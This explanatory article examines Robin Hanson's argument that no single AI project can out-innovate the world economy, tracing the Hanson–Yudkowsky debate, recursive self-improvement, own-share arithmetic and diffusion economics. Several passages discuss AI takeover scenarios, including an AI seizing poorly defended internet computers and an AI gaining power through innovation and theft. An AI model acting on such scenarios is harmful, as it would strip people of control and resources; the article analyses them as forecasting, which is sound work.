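# The argument that no single AI project can out-innovate the rest of the world economy

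## The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate and the ideas it rests on

The argument that no single AI project can out-innovate the rest of the world economy is an objection to the forecast that some research team will build an AI that improves itself in private and soon becomes far more capable than anything else on Earth. The economist Robin Hanson answers that innovation comes in many small pieces from a great many people and firms, so a project working in private would have to produce more technological progress than the rest of the world combined. He thinks that very unlikely. The main reply is that software is easy to copy, so a project with one AI that is a good researcher could run thousands of copies and stop needing outsiders.

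This claim is easily confused with two related ones. A project can have a lead, in the sense of owning the best AI system, while still getting most of its ideas from elsewhere. A project that did out-innovate everybody else would not automatically outgrow them, which would mean producing more than half of the world's economic output. The original debaters often used the phrase "take over the world" for all three.

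### From blog posts to a staged debate

Hanson developed the objection in a long argument with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the theory and dangers of advanced AI. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) contains nearly all of the exchange. When the book came out, Hanson was an associate professor of economics at George Mason University who had trained in physics and philosophy and worked for nine years as a computer researcher. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which published the book. He took the core of his forecast from the mathematician I. J. Good, who had reasoned that a machine smarter than its designers would also be better at designing machines.

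In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky shared a blog, *Overcoming Bias*, where they argued from June to December. Hanson opened the main round in November by discussing UberTool, an imaginary company that secretly improves its own tools, and the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. Yudkowsky replied with a series of essays on evolution, brains and self-improving programs. They used the word "foom" for what is better called a local takeoff, a rapid rise in AI capability inside one project that leaves the rest of the world behind.

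Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person on 29 June 2011, at a private event at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. Yudkowsky spoke for the motion and Hanson against. At the event, Hanson recalled the motion as the claim that, by the standard of the farming and industrial revolutions, "intelligence-explosion first movers will soon dominate a larger fraction of the future world". In his write-up a few days later, he worded it as the claim that first movers "will quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world". The added "much" makes this version harder to defend. The audience voted 45 to 40 in favour before the debate and 33 to 32 against afterwards.

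Hanson put "won" in quotation marks when describing his own result, and remarked that contrarians usually win such debates. His modesty was justified, because twenty fewer people voted the second time, while the margin shifted by only six votes. The main change was that the audience had become less sure. The motion was also about shares of the future world, so even a lopsided vote would not have settled whether one project could make more technical progress than everybody else.

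In February 2013 Hanson restated his position again to answer Yudkowsky's complaint that he kept forcing AI into a favourite historical analogy.

### They agreed about speed

Hanson expected AI to change a great deal, though readers can easily mistake him for a doubter. In 2008 he thought machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and he expected it to bring a jump in the whole economy's growth rate. World output was then doubling roughly every sixteen years. Hanson used the pattern of earlier jumps to project a new doubling time of between a week and a month.

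Yudkowsky expected something faster still, with the decisive part taking weeks or hours, though he said his argument would hold equally well if the takeoff lasted two years. He noted that most critics objected to the "fast" in his scenario, whereas Hanson objected to the "local". Hanson agreed, saying at Jane Street that growth could be very fast on a world scale and that the issue was how local it would be.

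They also pictured different machines. Hanson thought that emulations, which are working computer models of scanned human brains, would probably arrive before any AI written from scratch. He imagined large numbers of them competing for work, while Yudkowsky imagined one program in one laboratory. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and he thought Yudkowsky's figure was over 10%. Neither man thought the other's scenario was impossible, and Hanson was glad that somebody was working on Yudkowsky's.

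Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed partly about how much growth the scenario needed. Hanson measured capability by something like economic product and estimated that it required more than twenty orders of magnitude of growth, about sixty doublings, in roughly a week. Yudkowsky rejected that figure. He imagined some years of human work to bring the AI to a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of self-improvement before it could build molecular machinery, and further growth after that.

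### Recursive self-improvement and the factor k

In recursive self-improvement, an AI improves AI systems, and the improved systems are better at making the next improvement. Yudkowsky used a bond to explain what is special about this process. Someone who spends the interest each year collects money at a steady rate, so total receipts after *t* years are *y = m·t*. Someone who reinvests the interest has receipts that grow in proportion to what has already accumulated, so *dy/dt = m·y*, which gives the compound-interest curve *y = e^(m·t)*. The bond is the same in both cases, but reinvestment turns its output into new input. Human researchers have improved their tools and methods for centuries while using the same kind of brain, but an AI that redesigns AI would also change what does the research.

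Yudkowsky borrowed a number from nuclear physics to describe whether such a loop keeps going. In a reactor, *k* is the average number of neutrons from one splitting atom that split another atom. In AI, it is the average number of further improvements that each improvement leads to.

The value *k* = 1 is a threshold. One improvement sets off *k* others, each of those sets off *k* more, and the *n*th round adds *k* to the power *n*. If *k* is below 1, the total, including the first improvement, can't exceed 1/(1 − *k*), which is 2 when *k* is 0.5 and 10 when *k* is 0.9. At 1 the total grows without limit, and above 1 each round also adds more improvements than the last.

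Yudkowsky's example was the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started under a Chicago sports field in December 1942. Its *k* was 1.0006, and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. Had *k* been about a tenth of one percent lower, at 0.9994, a single neutron would have led to some 1,700 in all before the chain died out.

He expected self-improving programs to fall on one side or the other in the same way. Some existing programs were already on the low side. A compiler that optimises its own code gains speed once and then has nothing left to gain. EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Doug Lenat that could revise its own rules of thumb, improved for a while and then stopped. A program on the high side would keep improving, and Yudkowsky thought a gradual course between the two would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. He warned that *k* was a metaphor here.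 A programmer cannot apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice, so progress should not be expected to rise as smoothly and calculably as the reaction in a reactor.

The mathematics did not persuade Hanson. He said that dozens of factors speed one another up in real economies, and the combined result is usually just exponential growth. Anyone who models only two of them and leaves out diminishing returns can get equations that go to infinity. He compared the result to the business plans of internet start-ups, whose sales forecasts stay flat for a year or two and then shoot upwards.

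A *k* above 1 also doesn't show that a takeoff would be local, because it leaves open where the next improvements happen. Yudkowsky held that human knowledge has long fed on itself with *k* above 1, and that chain reaction runs through the whole world. A local takeoff needs *k* to exceed 1 when one counts only the improvements that the project makes itself. Suppose each advance leads to 1.5 further ones worldwide, and a tenth of those occur inside the project that made it. The project's own *k* is then 0.15, so its chain of improvements would die out if it were cut off from everyone else. At Jane Street, Yudkowsky accepted that a project that does a very small fraction of all the thinking about AI does not go critical by itself. But he denied that the thinking would be spread across so many projects, since he expected most of the progress to come from a few large insights into the design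 of minds.

### Three earlier jumps in growth

Hanson drew his evidence about locality from the long-run history of growth. He counted three times when growth rose suddenly and stayed high: the arrival of humans about two million years ago, farming about ten thousand years ago, and industry about two hundred years ago. By his account, the growth rate rose a hundredfold or more each time, within a period that was short by the standards of the previous era.

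Hanson was interested in who gained from each transition. Humans displaced their nearest relatives almost completely, because a useful gene cannot cross from one species to another and chimpanzees had no way to copy what humans did. He estimated that the gains from farming were split about evenly between the first farmers, who spread over new land, and their neighbours, who copied them and intermarried with them. Edinburgh and other places that industrialised early got some advantage, but they needed a large economy around them, and others could imitate them. He concluded that the gains have been spread more evenly with each transition, mainly because information leaks more easily than it used to, helped by shared standards.

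Three cases are little evidence of a trend. Hanson called them a useful but weak guide, and he gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as before. Industry also fits the trend imperfectly, since he granted that Northern Europe as a whole came closer to taking over the world than Edinburgh did. His explanation, that latecomers share in the gains when they can copy the first movers or trade with them, is more valuable than the trend itself. In 2008 he therefore wrote that he expected a worldwide jump unless the barriers to sharing turned out to be more like those between humans and chimpanzees than those of the farming and industrial ages.

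Yudkowsky compared self-improving AI to the first molecule that copied itself and the first human minds. In both cases, a new process for finding good designs appeared in one place, and nothing outside could take part in it. He pointed out that a person cannot install a better algorithm for the cortex, even though machines might trade such improvements freely among themselves. This is a strong reason to expect AI systems to pull ahead of unaided humans, but a much weaker reason to expect one AI project to pull ahead of the others, which have AI systems of their own. For that, Yudkowsky needed a separate argument that it is hard for differently built AI systems to share improvements.

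### Which abstractions to trust

The choice of examples reflected a dispute about method. Yudkowsky objected that growth statistics all come from a world in which human brains did the thinking, at the speed of human neurons. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, depends partly on how fast human engineers work. If minds that ran a million times faster replaced those engineers, the old curve would no longer be a guide. He asked whether chips would have improved on the same timetable if computers in 1970 had been able to run researchers as good as humans.

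Hanson answered that every new thing differs from the old ones in some way, and that people understand it through abstractions, which are descriptions that keep some features and drop others. For example, you can estimate the cost of carrying a hammer from its weight and volume, and judge how it will look on a wall from its texture. Since anyone can invent an abstraction, he wanted to rely on those that had already worked in cases where people can check the answer. For a broad rise in the capability of a large system, he thought the best abstractions came from the economics of growth, where hundreds of researchers had spent decades testing ideas against data and against each other.

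Yudkowsky replied that past data usually fit several abstractions. The record of Moore's law, for example, fits the view that chips improve with time as well as it fits the view that they improve with the money or thinking that goes into them. These views lead to different predictions only when one of these factors changes. He also asked what tested abstraction would have let an observer foresee the effects of human intelligence before it existed. Hanson conceded that such an observer might not have had enough information to do so.

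Their sharpest exchange was about Hanson's growth model, in which machine workers get cheaper over time. Yudkowsky objected that the model left out workers who think faster than people. Hanson replied that its single quantity for labour covers everything about the workforce, including speed. Yudkowsky answered that having a hundred times as many researchers differs from having researchers who work a hundred times as fast, because the steps in research build on one another. Hanson conceded that a model could reasonably treat the speed of research workers separately. This was a significant concession, but it concerns how fast research would go, not whether one project alone would have the fast researchers.

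In the 2013 restatement, Hanson granted that an AI's ability to redesign itself would be a new factor in growth. But he argued that dozens of factors have come and gone over a few million years, and the overall growth rate jumped and stayed up only three times. One more factor is therefore unlikely to produce a takeoff unless there is a particular reason to think it is the right kind. Yudkowsky believed he had given that reason when he argued that self-redesign improves the system doing the research.

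### How economists think about ideas

Hanson's case relies on two properties of ideas that economists take for granted. First, ideas are "non-rival", meaning that one person's use of an idea does not use it up. When one farmer rotates crops, the method works just as well for every other farmer, whereas a loaf of bread is gone once someone eats it. Second, ideas are hard to keep private. Patents and secrecy help, but a product on sale reveals something of how it works, employees change jobs, researchers publish, and spies steal. This spread is called diffusion.

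The spread of innovations narrows the gap between competitors. In 2008 Hanson listed factors that determine how far the best firm in a race gets ahead of the rest. Leaks, shared standards and the need to buy inputs from one another all narrow the gap. It widens when a design's quality depends on a few crucial choices. Yudkowsky agreed with every item and added others, including how quickly a competitor's output becomes its own input. He also pointed out that many can use a design at once, but not the same computing power. An AI that seized badly defended computers on the internet could keep other AIs from using them.

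A project can try to keep its own ideas secret while reading what everyone else publishes. That may well give it a lead, since it can use the world's ideas as well as its own. But the lead still depends on outsiders, and the project forgoes the improvements they would have made to its work.

Endogenous growth theory is the branch of economics that tries to explain where new ideas come from, instead of treating progress as something that comes from outside the economy. During the debate, Yudkowsky singled out one model from this field in which people make new ideas by combining old ones three at a time. With *N* ideas there are *N*(*N* − 1)(*N* − 2)/6 possible combinations, so 100 ideas give 161,700 and 200 ideas give about 1.3 million. The possibilities soon outnumber the people who could try them, and progress then depends on how many people are looking. Yudkowsky thought this was a poor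 account of how people have ideas. He also doubted that good ideas are so plentiful, and said his friends in venture capital would laugh at the notion. The model's conclusion depends only on the assumption that there are more ideas than people to explore them. If that is true, researchers are the scarce input, and an AI that can do research would be a new supply of them.

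## The argument, premise by premise

Hanson's objection is about whether one project could out-innovate the rest of the world economy. A project could succeed in other ways, and much of the debate over his objection concerns those.

### Having a lead, out-innovating and outgrowing

A firm can take the lead with very little original work. A firm that uses everything its competitors publish and adds one trade secret may have a better product than any of them, even if the secret accounts for a hundredth of what went into the product. Yudkowsky called such an addition a cherry on top of the progress a firm gets from the outside world.

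Out-innovating depends on where people or machines do the inventing, so even a laboratory that has never sold anything could do it.

Outgrowing is about shares of economic output. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines an extreme version, in which the leading country eventually produces over 99% of world output. Output depends on workers, factories and raw materials as well as ideas, and inventors often collect very little of the value of their ideas. Yudkowsky asked whether Einstein died with even 0.1% of the value he had created. A country might also outgrow the rest without inventing most of what it uses, for example by seizing unclaimed resources in space.

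People who talk about taking over the world may have military power in mind instead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough technological and other superiority to achieve complete world domination. A lead might be enough for that. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that a project could get there even if AI turned out like the Industrial Revolution, only ten to a hundred times faster. Kokotajlo later withdrew some of this support in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, which says that one of the key arguments had an important flaw and offers an improved version. If some version holds up, one project could end up in control even if Hanson is right about innovation.

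### A firm that keeps its tools to itself

Some tools help improve other tools, and sometimes these improvements form a loop. A better lathe cuts better screws, for instance, and better screws make a more accurate lathe. When the loop is short and each tool greatly improves the next, the whole set can improve quickly. Hanson thought these bursts usually end soon.

In the story, a company called UberTool has chosen a set of tools that it expects to improve one another in this way, and it asks a venture capitalist for millions. It may sell a few minor patents, but it will keep the main improvements and use them to make its own tool developers more productive. UberTool plans to stay closed until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince the investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working, since the prize is so large that a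 tiny chance might justify the money.

UberTool's plan has nearly everything that people fear from a self-improving AI, including the self-improvement loop, the secrecy and the sudden appearance at the end. Anyone who finds UberTool absurd but takes the AI project seriously has to explain what difference the AI makes. Yudkowsky's first answer was that the company would need an invention as important as animal brains or human brains. He would also distrust an UberTool that talked about return on investment, because he thought people who really believed in such a tool would not.

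### Engelbart's team

The next day, Hanson offered a real example. In 1962 Douglas Engelbart published *Augmenting Human Intellect*, which proposed using computers to build a set of tools that would rapidly improve one another. He then led a skilled team that worked on the plan for years. In 1968 they showed the results to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco, who saw the first public demonstration of a computer mouse, along with hypertext, email and video conferencing.

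Hanson said that Engelbart came closer to carrying out an UberTool plan than anyone else he knew of. Engelbart understood the most powerful invention of the century soon after it appeared and foresaw in detail how people would use it. Yet his team displaced almost nobody, and it broke up after he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Their tools had not made them radically more productive, even at improving the tools themselves.

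Besides key ideas, most tools need thousands of small insights before they work well, and these usually build up across a large community of people who make and use the tools. Hanson therefore did not think that Engelbart had missed a few key ideas, and doubted that travelling forward in time to watch a demonstration of modern software would have helped him much. It would have shown him what a good word processor looks like, but not the many small fixes that make one pleasant to use all day.

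This is only one case, and it is an imperfect test because Engelbart showed his inventions in public, never claimed that his team could take over the world, and ran out of money. It still deserves more weight than an ordinary failure, since Hanson picked it as the most promising attempt he could find.

Yudkowsky had a different explanation. He thought Engelbart's computers helped with the visible part of intellectual work, such as cutting and pasting text, but left the brain to come up with the ideas as before. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the effort of writing goes into the mechanics of typing, a tool he expected to make writers 20% more productive would make them only 2% more productive. Engelbart was also just one person, and his tools could not make other people as clever as he was.

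Hanson found such low figures hard to believe. He asked whether an office worker with modern computer tools was really only 10% more productive than one with the tools of 1950. Yudkowsky replied that office work was the wrong example, because the gains that mattered were those people could use to make still better tools.

Both explanations fit Engelbart's failure, but they have different consequences for AI. If the team failed because it lacked thousands of small insights from other people, an AI project working alone would lack them too. If it failed because the tools did not improve anybody's thinking, an AI that does the thinking would escape the problem. Engelbart's team was small and its tools did little of the thinking, so its failure can't show which explanation is right.

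### The argument in four steps

Hanson spread his reasoning over several posts and talks. Put in order, it runs as follows:

1. Technological progress consists mostly of many small innovations, which many different parties make.
2. So any one project produces only a small part of the progress that it uses. In other words, its own share is small.
3. So when a project makes its own researchers more productive, its total rate of progress barely rises.
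4. What the project does discover spreads to everyone else.

Therefore, one project cannot out-innovate the rest of the world.

At Jane Street, Yudkowsky summed up Hanson's view in much the same way. Yudkowsky himself believes that progress in AI depends mostly on a few large insights, which challenges step 1. If innovation in AI is lumpy, meaning that a few large advances account for most of the gain, one team might find several of them before anyone else does.

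The objection from copying is that step 1 is true but step 2 does not follow from it, because a project that ran ten thousand copies of an automated researcher might make all the small pieces itself. Hanson's side can reply that copies of one AI think too much alike to replace a varied crowd, or that copies do not supply the chips and experiments that research needs.

Step 3 is arithmetic, so anyone who rejects it has to reject the assumptions behind the sum. Critics could dispute step 4 by arguing that a project could keep its secrets, or move so quickly that whatever its rivals copied would already be out of date.

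Refuting step 4 alone does not refute the argument, because out-innovating depends on who makes a discovery, and a discovery still counts as the project's after everyone has copied it. A project that kept all its discoveries secret but made only a small share of the world's total would still fall far short of out-innovating the rest of the world. Diffusion matters mainly because it removes the project's lead. It can also increase innovation outside the project, since rivals who copy better research tools become better researchers.

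### The arithmetic of the own share

Call the total rate of progress that a project uses 1, and let *s* be its own share. The project then produces *s* of this progress, and outsiders produce the remaining 1 − *s*. Now suppose that a new tool multiplies the output of the project's researchers by *m*, while everyone outside carries on as before. The new rate is

*rate* = (1 − *s*) + *s·m*

and the gain over the old rate is *s*(*m* − 1).

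Yudkowsky supplied the standard example. If a project creates 1% of the progress that it uses, and a tool makes its researchers 50% more productive, its total rate of progress becomes 0.99 + 0.01 × 1.5 = 1.005 times the old rate, a gain of 0.5%. Yudkowsky remarked that a gain like that is easily lost in the noise. Companies and universities routinely put obstacles in front of their own scientists that reduce the scientists' output by more than 10%.

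With the same 1% share, a much better tool that makes the project's researchers a hundred times as productive raises its rate of progress to 0.99 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99, just under double. The project now makes 1.00 of that 1.99 itself, just over half, so it has only just out-innovated the rest of the world. In general, a project out-innovates the rest of the world when *s·m* > 1 − *s*, or equivalently when *m* > (1 − *s*)/*s*. The threshold for *m* is 99 for a project with a 1% share and 999 for one with a 0.1% share.

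The final case is a project that already makes half of the progress it uses. The modest tool that raises productivity by 50% gives it a rate of 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.25. This 25% gain is fifty times the gain from the same tool for the project with a 1% share.

| Own share before | Productivity multiplier | New rate of progress | Gain | Own share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5 | 1.005 | 0.5% | 1.5% |
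| 1% | 100 | 1.99 | 99% | 50.3% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.25 | 25% | 60% |

The last column matters because a project's own share can change. After the hundredfold improvement, the project that started with a 1% share has about half, and the next 50% improvement will raise its total progress by about 25%. A small share makes modest improvements nearly worthless to a closed project, but it is much less of an obstacle to a project that can multiply its research output by a hundred or more.

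### What the formula assumes

The formula adds inside and outside progress together, as if more of one could always make up for less of the other, which is often false. If every improvement in a project's software needs a matching improvement in chips, and outsiders make the chips, then a hundredfold increase in software research gains nothing until the chips improve. In that case, the formula makes the project look stronger than it is.

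The result also depends on what counts as progress. A leading AI company might produce a large share of new ideas about training AI systems, a smaller share of all progress in computing, and a tiny share of all technological progress. Putting the share for training methods into the formula gives a result only about training methods. To reach a conclusion about the world economy, one would also have to show that better training methods let the company do the rest of the world's research.

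The formula also assumes that outsiders keep sharing their work with a project that shares nothing back, and that they never get hold of its tool. If instead the tool spreads and works equally well for everyone, progress everywhere rises by 50%. The rate of progress of a project with a 1% share then goes from 1 to 1.5, compared with only 1.005 if it had kept the tool secret. The project would progress far faster by giving the tool away, though it would lose its lead. Yudkowsky described the same choice for a company, which can give its own people a 10% boost or sell the product and give lots of people a 10% boost.

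If outsiders get a tool that multiplies their output by *n*, the project's new share depends on the ratio of *m* to *n*. When the two are equal, everyone progresses faster and the project's share stays the same. For example, an AI that made research a thousand times as productive in every laboratory would transform the world without helping any one laboratory out-innovate the others. To out-innovate everyone else combined, a project that starts with 1% needs *m* to be about a hundred times *n*.

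Finally, *m* represents a single jump, but in the feared scenario one improvement leads to another. Yudkowsky considered a company whose 50% boost leads to a further 10% and then a further 1%, with a thousand times as many brains outside the company as inside it. The three boosts multiply to about 1.67. If every brain contributes equally, the company's total progress rises by less than 0.07%. To do better, the company would need its own *k* to exceed 1, which is harder when its share is small.

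### What Yudkowsky accepted and what he disputed

Yudkowsky worked through the 1% example in *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive*, a November 2008 post replying to Hanson. He agreed that Engelbart would have failed if he had tried the UberTool plan, because computer hardware and software take too much human labour and no company could automate that labour away as a one-off cost. A company that sells its services and guards its secrets may do well, but in Yudkowsky's words that is "not having more technological progress inside than outside". He was using Hanson's standard, and he accepted step 3 for ordinary tools.

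He then wrote that the story would be different "if your UberTool was itself a mind" and could take over more and more of the outside world's intellectual work. An ordinary tool makes the people inside a project somewhat better at their jobs. An AI that does research could also do the jobs of people outside the project, and each job it takes over raises the project's share. The disagreement is therefore about whether AI would make *s* large, and whether it would do so for one project before the others.

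Yudkowsky developed the idea the next day. Engelbart had to buy his chips from a company such as Intel and his power from an electricity company, and improving his own tools improved neither the chips nor the power. When a project does more for itself, its discoveries can improve more of its work. Yudkowsky guessed that someone who received a modern computer sent back to 1950 could not use it to take over the world, because computing depends on chip factories. A machine that could build almost anything from atoms, including copies of itself, would be more dangerous if it came with a library of designs. If it also contained a working emulation of a human researcher, it would no longer need outsiders for research either.

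But Yudkowsky also described how this could happen without giving anyone a sudden advantage. A machine might at first make 25% of its own parts, then 50%, 90% and 99%, and still need one expensive chip from somebody else. By the time one country had machines that could copy themselves completely, others would have machines nearly as good. He was willing to believe manufacturing would develop this gradually, mainly because designing complicated things would remain difficult.

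Research might go the same way, with AI systems taking over a quarter of the work, then half, then nearly all of it, in a dozen laboratories at roughly the same time. Yudkowsky thought races would become much less stable under these conditions, because a small discovery could speed up all later research before anyone else had it. That is a good reason to worry about small leads, but it doesn't show that any particular lead would grow until one project did most of the world's innovation. Showing that requires comparing how fast the leader improves with how fast its rivals catch up.

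### Hanson's later statement

In *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), Hanson was more explicit that a local takeoff would require an AI with a new design so powerful that it could outdo the rest of the world at learning useful knowledge. He didn't count running on silicon or being able to rewrite its own code as reasons to expect this, since every competing AI team would have the same advantages, which is the case in which *m* and *n* rise together.

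He returned to the subject in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about an economy of emulated human minds. Muehlhauser (2016) reproduced the main passage in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. In the passage, a small team with tiny resources finds a big innovation in AI software design, which helps it find several related ones. The team's AI soon becomes "more effective than the entire rest of the world put together" at some combination of innovation and theft. It uses this ability to gain resources until it is more powerful than the rest of the world economy, all within days or months.

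This version distinguishes out-innovating from outgrowing. The AI first gets better than everyone else at certain tasks, and only then gains most of the power. Hanson also counted other AIs as part of the outside world that the project has to beat. The mention of theft adds another route, because a project that was very good at stealing resources could outgrow the world without out-innovating it. The own-share formula doesn't apply to that route.

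Hanson gave fifteen reasons to think the whole scenario unlikely. Many support step 1, including his claims that an AI system's overall design has mattered only modestly for its performance, that most economic progress does not come from basic research, and that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses. He also argued that intelligence is not vastly more productive in research than in other work, which is a reason to expect a smaller *m*. The list is very compressed. A reader complained that the works Hanson cited did not support such strong assertions, and Muehlhauser agreed.

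None of the fifteen reasons is about copying, although copied minds are central to the economy the book describes. Hanson could reply, as the passage suggests, that the other AIs in the outside world could run copies too. That reply is much stronger if several projects get a good automated researcher at about the same time than if one gets it well before the rest.

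## Does innovation come in many small pieces from many sources?

The first two steps of Hanson's argument combine a claim about the size of innovations with a claim about who makes them, and either claim could be true without the other. In 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, the neural-network design behind nearly all of today's language models. It was a large advance by one company, and every other company was free to use it. Conversely, one big laboratory might make thousands of small improvements and keep them all to itself. A project's share of progress depends on who makes the advances. Their size matters indirectly, because a small team has a better chance of making most of the progress when a few ideas account for most of the gain.

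### Hanson's case that large insights are rare

Hanson relied mainly on studies of innovation in general. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, he wrote that this literature finds most of the value of innovation in many small innovations. Widely useful innovations are rarer and usually need many smaller ones to support them. Intelligence covers practically every mental task, so an insight that improved all of it at once would be an extreme case of a widely useful innovation.

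In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson said that the best available locomotive has improved somewhat unevenly since about 1800, but that the biggest jumps make up a small fraction of the total improvement. His most concrete measure was how often researchers cite one another's papers. He said that citations are distributed in much the same way in every field, and that the most cited papers receive a fairly small part of the total. He therefore saw no reason to expect AI research to depend more than other fields on a few large advances.

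Citations are a weak measure of value, though, because a later article may cite the paper that made its whole field possible only once, the same as a paper that supplied a minor fact. Evidence from patents, unlike that from citations, suggests that value is concentrated. In *International Technology Diffusion*, a survey of the economic evidence, Keller (2004) noted that a small number of patents account for most of the value of all patents. Hanson could answer that inventors never patent much of what they invent, including most small improvements. But if value is that concentrated among patents, the innovation literature supports him less than he suggested.

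Hanson also had evidence from AI. Yudkowsky admired the design of EURISKO, Doug Lenat's self-revising program, but Lenat concluded from it that the main obstacle was a lack of knowledge, because the more a system knows, the faster it can learn. Lenat went on to build Cyc, a huge hand-written store of common-sense facts. Hanson conceded that Cyc still did not learn fast, and thought Lenat might have collected too little knowledge or the wrong kind. The two projects are weak evidence for either side, since both stalled, EURISKO with a clever design but little knowledge and Cyc with a lot of knowledge but no good way to learn.

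Hanson's other observations about AI have held up better. He said older researchers told one another that new designs were nearly always rearrangements of old ones, and that most successes came when hardware got cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power. His example was Watson, the IBM program that had just won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* by combining many small contributions.

In *Is the City-ularity Near?*, a chapter of the book by Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson compared designing a mind to designing a city. Land in New York is very valuable because of how the city is organised, yet nobody fully understands why it works. Hanson imagined some geniuses finding a deep theory of cities and using it to build a new one. Its success would attract people and money, which would pay for better theories and designs, until the city ruled the world. Nobody worries about this, Hanson argued,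 because a city works well when people get many details right. He thought minds were similar, with parts that depend on one another so closely that gradual change works better than a complete redesign.

The comparison assumes an answer to the question in dispute, which is whether minds, unlike cities, can be explained by a deep theory. It also ignores that AI researchers routinely copy their models, rearrange the copies overnight and discard any that turn out badly, which nobody can do with New York.

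### Yudkowsky's six reasons to expect large ones

At the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky gave six reasons to think that powerful insights into the design of minds were still undiscovered. One was that, on intelligence tests, people who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others, which suggests that they all depend on something general that a designer might learn to increase. Hanson answered that the correlation has other possible causes. People with different talents may marry each other, skill at one task may help with another, or brains may differ in some general chemical resource, and none of these would mean that cleverer people have brains of a different design.

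Yudkowsky also pointed to people's systematic mistakes in reasoning. Hanson replied that every mind has to give up some accuracy to save time and resources, and that it isn't clear people's biases do them much harm in ordinary choices. He expected cheaper computing to make future minds more reliable without any new insight.

Yudkowsky drew two of his reasons from comparing humans with chimpanzees. Humans completely dominated their nearest relatives, and a chimpanzee cannot do science at all, however much help it gets. Hanson attributed the domination to culture. Chimpanzees have a little, but language made human culture more precise and easier to pass on, while free hands and wider ranges gave people more use for it. Culture helps little until there is enough of it, so modest changes in the brain could have had an enormous effect. On science, he said that people of low intelligence can't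 do the most demanding jobs either, and nobody has shown that their brains lack some special part. Chimpanzees seem clever enough for many simple jobs, but they don't do them because, like most animals, they refuse to take orders.

Hanson's explanation is a good answer to anyone who infers a huge difference in design from a huge effect. But if a modest change can carry a species over a threshold, a modest change might do the same for an AI, and one team could find it. The explanation therefore leaves open how large an effect a small innovation can have.

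Yudkowsky's fifth reason was that people invented science, which sped up many fields at once. Hanson thought people had probably tried similar things before, in communities too small for these to succeed, and that science needed no change to the brain. The last reason was that researchers who aimed at general AI concentrated on architecture, the overall design of a system, and shared little content. Hanson answered that they were a small group and that the vast majority of AI researchers spent their time collecting and implementing small insights. He added that universities discourage big projects that combine a lot of content, because small changes to a large system are hard to publish. Researchers' choice of work is weak evidence in either direction.

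All six reasons are about whether such insights exist. Yudkowsky's argument for a local takeoff also requires that the team that finds one insight goes on to find the next. He expected this because the team's improved AI would help with the search. Hanson thought an insight that powerful was very unlikely.

### Lumpy ideas and lumpy tasks

The argument resumed after DeepMind, a Google company, built programs that beat the best human players at the board game Go. Later versions learned without studying human games, which Yudkowsky called strong evidence against the idea that an AI must slowly duplicate the work of human civilisation. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson answered that one big earthquake shouldn't much change estimates of how earthquakes are distributed, although two in a row would be stronger evidence. He agreed that the original program,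 AlphaGo, was a large single advance, but thought it was within the range seen over the previous seventy years of computing. The earthquake comparison works best with a long record of past events, and the record for AI is much shorter than the one for earthquakes. Hanson said that examples of big innovations that greatly improved a system's performance might change his mind.

Robin Hanson's February 2019 Overcoming Bias post *How Lumpy AI Services?* distinguished lumpy ideas from lumpy tasks. A task is lumpy if dividing it among several systems makes the result much worse. The post responded to a report by Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology. Drexler expected powerful AI to consist of many narrow services, such as translating text or testing software, often from separate firms. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, expected many tasks to be lumpy. In vision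 and language, a single network trained on the whole job had already beaten systems assembled from parts.

Hanson thought that people who expected one huge AI system were repeating the mistake of Marx and Engels, who predicted that a few giant firms would come to run everything. Economists have studied why they don't, under the heading of "make versus buy". Firms do best to make things themselves when those things must fit closely with the firm's main decisions, or when a contract with a supplier would be hard to write. Otherwise they usually do better to buy.

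Shah was closer to the truth about tasks, because general-purpose language models have since taken over many jobs that once had their own software. But a firm whose model translates, writes programs and answers medical questions may still have built it almost entirely on other people's ideas.

### How much of a country's progress comes from abroad

Economists have measured something close to the own share, but mostly for countries. In *International technology diffusion*, Eaton and Kortum (1999) built a model in which researchers in each country produce ideas of varying quality. An idea reaches other countries after a delay, and raises productivity there only if it is better than what people already use. Inventors pay for a foreign patent only when the invention seems worth protecting in that country, so patents help to show where ideas go. They fitted the model to data on patents, productivity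 and research from the United States, Japan, Germany, France and the United Kingdom.

In this kind of model, the growth of country *n* is proportional to a weighted sum of the new ideas *R* that each country *i* produces:

*growth of n* ∝ Σ *w_ni·R_i*, where *w_ni* = *ε_ni*/(*ε_ni* + *g*)

Here *ε_ni* is the speed at which ideas travel from *i* to *n*, and *g* is the long-run growth rate of the stock of ideas. The weight is zero if ideas never arrive and close to 1 if they arrive almost at once. A country's own share is its term divided by the whole sum. If every idea spread instantly, this would be its share of the world's new ideas. In the fitted model, the average idea takes about eleven years to cross a border. It takes about three weeks to spread at home, but Eaton and Kortum set the domestic speed beforehand instead of estimating it.

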